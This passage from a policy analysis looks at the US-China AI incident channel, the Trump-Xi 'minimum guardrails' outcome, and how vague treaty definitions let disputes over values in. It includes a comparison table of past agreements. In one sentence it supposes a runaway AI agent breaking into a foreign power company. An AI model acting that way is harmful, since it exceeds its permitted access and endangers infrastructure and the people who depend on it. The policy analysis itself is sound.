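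It may be hard to keep chips out of the AI talks for long. The first AI exchange was part of the trade consultations, and Bessent, who led the work on the incident channel, is also a trade negotiator. An official who handles both subjects could be tempted to offer more warnings in return for more chips. Sheehan advised the United States to refuse this kind of bargain.

The governments also still disagree about who should make rules for AI. In September, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, supported the dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, Stan reports. Two days after the texts came out, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the new channel looked more like the narrow American approach than China's broader one, which includes ethical guidelines. Guo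 didn't answer directly, and repeated that the UN should be the main venue for governing AI.

Kratsios's warning makes a broader pact less likely, but it also limits how far the incident channel can be extended to cover content. A body that could define AI incidents for every country would have to decide whether protest posts count. Without such a body, Washington and Beijing can each decide that for themselves, but neither can appeal to anyone if the other calls a serious accident too minor to mention.

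By October, officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one result of the next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". This was the main reported result apart from their understanding about military decisions. The article also reports that the United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting, and that Trump said on the day of the meeting that he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology.

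The term "minimum guardrails" leaves open what the guardrails protect, what they protect it from and who will build them. "Minimum" concerns how much risk is acceptable, but nobody has said where the minimum lies.

Neither government seems to have published a definition of an incident or a guardrail by early December. It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place separately from the leaders' own meeting, since The Korea Times had read the September text as referring to that meeting. Some analysts still see value in such modest steps. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability last. Officials who already know each other may find it easier to agree on a definition after a real accident than before one.

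### Which designs kept the dispute out?

| Agreement | Words that carry the duty | Who defines them | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea | Visible acts, such as aiming a gun | The text, with yearly meetings about disputed cases | Fewer serious incidents |
| Interpol, Article 3 | "Political" | Interpol | Catches some abuses, often late |
| Shanghai Convention | "Separatism", "extremism" | The text, but national law may go further | Supports the pursuit of dissidents abroad |
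| UN cybercrime convention | "Serious crime" | Each state, through its penalties | Too early to say |
| US-China incident channel | "Incident", with no published duty to report one | Nobody yet | Too early to say |

Only the naval agreement required something difficult of governments while keeping out the dispute over values. The incident channel has avoided the dispute so far by requiring very little. The dispute can arise at Interpol, but someone other than the accusing government has the power to decide. It can also arise under the Shanghai and UN texts because they rely on national law, so a government can widen what it asks of its neighbours by changing its own law, without negotiating with them. Russia did this when it raised a prison sentence, whether or not anyone in parliament was thinking of the treaty.

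Wording only partly explains why some agreements worked and others failed. American and Soviet sailors were equally likely to die in a collision, and each navy could watch the other. An AI company can hide an accident in its own data centre far more easily than a captain can hide a gun turret. The other country can see the accident only when it crosses the border, for example when a runaway agent breaks into a foreign power company. Even then, the victims' logs may show the break-in but not whether anyone intended it.

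The governments that signed the Shanghai Convention wanted broad cooperation against separatists, and would probably have got it under a stricter text. Loose definitions matter more when the parties want different things. A democracy that joins the UN cybercrime convention to catch fraudsters will also receive requests from other governments about their critics, and its officials will have to identify those requests.
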